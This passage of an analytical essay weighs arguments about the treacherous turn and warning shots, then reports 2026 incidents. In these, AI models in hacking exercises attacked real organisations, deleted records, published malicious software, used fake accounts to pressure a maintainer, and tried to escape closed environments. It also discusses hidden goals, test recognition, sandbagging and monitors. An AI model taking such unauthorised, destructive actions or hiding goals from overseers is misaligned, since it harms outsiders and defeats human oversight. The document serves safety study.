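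Mythos 5 later behaved unusually badly, and Anthropic now thinks that dropping the tasks was a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, it resumed training from a midway checkpoint with more of these tasks. It then scored the resulting model and the released one for biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The new model averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. The choice of training tasks therefore made a real difference to behaviour, one that the original tests had barely detected.

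### The treacherous turn

A developer could treat such failures as a measurement problem and build better tests. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case he called the treacherous turn, in which better tests of behaviour might not help. His argument has four premises.

1. An AI system has goals that conflict with what its developers want.
2. It understands that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out.
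3. It is willing to wait, and expects to keep its goals until the wait is over.
4. It can judge accurately whether misbehaving would succeed.

Such a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its developers only when they can no longer stop it.

A system that met only the first premise would give developers plenty of warning, because it would misbehave in front of its testers. If it also met the second and third, it would have a reason to behave well, but it could still warn developers by overestimating its strength and acting too soon. The fourth premise removes that last warning. It doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, only that the system becomes a good judge of its chances before it is strong enough to win.

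However, systems with bad goals would need very good judgement to avoid acting too early. Suppose they meet 10,000 tempting but hopeless opportunities before they are strong enough to succeed. If they misjudge one opportunity in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, at least one premature attempt is practically certain. If they misjudge one in 100,000, the chance of seeing any attempt falls to about 10%. Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case developers could see many attempts or none.

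Good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that might be hiding bad goals until it can act on them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has bad goals. Its test would expose 80% of the models that have bad goals and are careless about hiding them, but none of the careful ones, and a model with good goals would always pass. If every model with bad goals would be careless, a pass lowers the chance of bad goals to 2%. If half would be careful, a pass lowers it only to 6%, and if all would be, it stays at 10%. The same test becomes less informative as models get better at looking ahead. Models can sometimes recognise tests, and can sometimes deliberately underperform on them.

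Bostrom also described how people might misread the trend. Early systems would have accidents because they were not intelligent enough, and more intelligent ones would have fewer. People would conclude that greater intelligence makes AI safer, which would be true until a system became intelligent enough to turn against them.

### The argument over warning shots

Researchers disagree about whether the world would get a warning shot, a visible failure that falls short of catastrophe. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that it probably would. He reasoned that weaker systems are easier to correct, and that they are also more likely to be caught misbehaving because they are worse at predicting when people will notice.

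But Carlsmith expected such signs to become rarer as systems became more capable, whether or not anyone had solved the underlying problem. A developer who penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. People would then notice fewer lies, just as they would if the model had become honest. He also doubted that warnings would be enough even if people understood them. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem has continued to grow.

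The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo were more pessimistic about deception. In an online debate around the end of 2020, Hubinger argued that a deceptive system would exist in many similar copies, which could all wait and then act together. Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. The captain may therefore see no failed attempts, even though the sailors' discontent and strength grew gradually.

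Rohin Shah, whose team at Google DeepMind later based its safety planning on approximate continuity, was not convinced. People deceive each other all the time and often get caught, and he saw no reason to expect AI systems to wait until they could take over the world before deceiving anyone. He accepted that there might be no failed takeover attempt before a successful one, but thought smaller failures were very likely. He gave rough probabilities, assuming that progress was continuous and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI systems could cause the harm in question.

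| Kind of warning shot | One of Shah's examples | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | An assistant pretends that it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Something the law would punish | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | – | 20% |

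The disagreement was partly about what counts as a warning and partly about how people would respond. Hubinger would count a deceptive model that caused obvious harm after its release while trying to avoid detection, but not one that researchers caught in a laboratory. Shah did not automatically exclude laboratory cases. Kokotajlo expected small failures to make people only moderately more careful, whereas Shah thought they could make people much more careful.

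In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "maybe" but expect such warnings to do little good. They argue that any system that fails clumsily enough to serve as a warning will be much weaker than the one they fear, so people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think people have mostly dismissed the signs so far, such as models that cheat on programming tasks or pretend to share their developers' aims.

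They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a failure. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. They argue that an AI company can only retrain its model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

A more hopeful argument, made in 2026 before that summer's incidents, starts from the unevenness of AI abilities. A system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others may overestimate its chances or misunderstand an obstacle, and the fourth premise rules out such mistakes. Developers also replace their models often, which weakens the third premise. A system that expected to lose its goals in the next round of training would have a reason to act early, even with poor odds.

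### Models that entered real systems

The incidents of 2026 partly test these arguments. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases from capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such exercises, and the instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack.

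| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | Broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Attacked the company in four runs, downloading user data and deleting records |
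| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | Broke into another organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet while looking for a solution | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |

Anthropic first disclosed three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought then that they were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real targets in the belief that these were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that this view was too generous, and it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had reasoned in a biased way and recklessly pursued their task when this could cause harm.

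The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. During the incident, it recognised signs of the real internet as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it explained almost all of it away during the task.

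Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, and made it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route every time only when a message stated outright that the system was live and on the public internet.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that the company was real but assuming it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the user told the model so.

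Small details could change whether a model stopped. A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came right before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. A tester who had seen only the original run could have concluded that this model was fairly careful.

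In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between models and no goals beyond the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 even tried to give up eight times. The models did harm openly while trying to finish their assigned task, so these were not treacherous turns.

AISI had a separate incident in July, during an exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), which means it happened in only one of the other 79. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts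 to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says that this caused no real-world harm. Because the model deceived an outsider, Anthropic's finding of no concealment should not be applied to this case.

At first, AISI's researchers could not tell when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this in simulated versions of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A mistaken belief about being in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

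### Signs in earlier models

Earlier models had shown milder forms of the same tendencies. Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical, and that Mythos Preview recklessly searched a computer for login details. The company does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. It knew about the tendencies, but its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe they could become. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

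A serious warning had also gone unnoticed. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find out until at least August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in the first disclosure had also not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

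Simulations that Anthropic built after the incidents offer some evidence on whether the right tests could have given a warning. They recreated similar situations, and Anthropic ran them on older and newer models. In one, models were given an impossible hacking exercise, and Anthropic counted severely harmful actions such as breaking into an outsider's system. Another tested whether models would try to get out of a closed environment to complete ordinary technical work.

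| Model, from older to newer | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If Anthropic had run these tests earlier, it would have known well before Mythos 5 that its models sometimes behaved this way, but it could hardly have predicted how much worse Mythos 5 would be. The four earlier models ranged from 21% to 39% in the first test, and attempts to get out had been falling since Sonnet 4.6. The scores for biased reasoning would have been even more misleading, because Mythos Preview did much better than older models and Mythos 5 then did worse again.

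The percentages are unreliable. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in simulations, and the models did harm only after correctly concluding that the situation was not real, or at least that the people in it were not.

A more timely test took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra, though by then the testers knew from the summer's incidents what to look for. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model took unsanctioned hostile actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The testers had turned off the safeguards meant to block such actions, so the result does not show how often the released system would take them.

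### How the arguments have fared

The events fit Carlsmith's first expectation well. Models misbehaved before they were capable of causing a catastrophe, and they did so in tests, where people could discover and correct the behavior. Something in Shah's second category has arguably happened too, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime in most countries, though his examples involved deliberate deception.

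It is harder to tell whether signs are becoming rarer for the reason Carlsmith feared. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have learned better habits from their training, or they may have recognised that they were being watched. Anthropic found that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm even when they concluded that a situation was fake, which supports the first explanation. OpenAI's newer model behaved worse, so the signs are not becoming rarer at every developer.

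Mythos 5 also had uneven abilities. It was skilled enough to compromise a security company, yet it concluded, against most of the evidence, that the company was part of a game. A system with such poor judgement would probably be bad at waiting for the right moment. But judgement can improve with training like any other ability, so developers may not keep getting warnings of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares were right that the signs would be ambiguous. Anthropic took more than a month to decide that its models had misbehaved, and it never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, though the experiment with extra training tasks identified one likely contributor. Much of its remedy was to change the training until the behaviour became less common, as *If Anyone Builds It* would lead one to expect. But the response went beyond retraining. Anthropic installed monitors that stop a test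 when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and AISI stopped allowing internet access as standard. In September, Amodei called for slower development, but development did not stop.

None of this tests what Hubinger and Kokotajlo predicted about deception. In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search, of about 481 million records, which found no further incident as serious as the four. A search like that can detect a reckless model from its actions, but it would miss a patient one, which would have left no evidence in the records.

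If a system were hiding a goal and waiting to act on it, the evidence would have to come from inside the model. Anthropic tried two methods of reading Mythos 5's internal activity to see whether it matched what the model wrote. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, one method picked up an internal signal that they were real. That method sometimes produces false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. This work is still far from a test that could find a hidden goal in a model that had never misbehaved.
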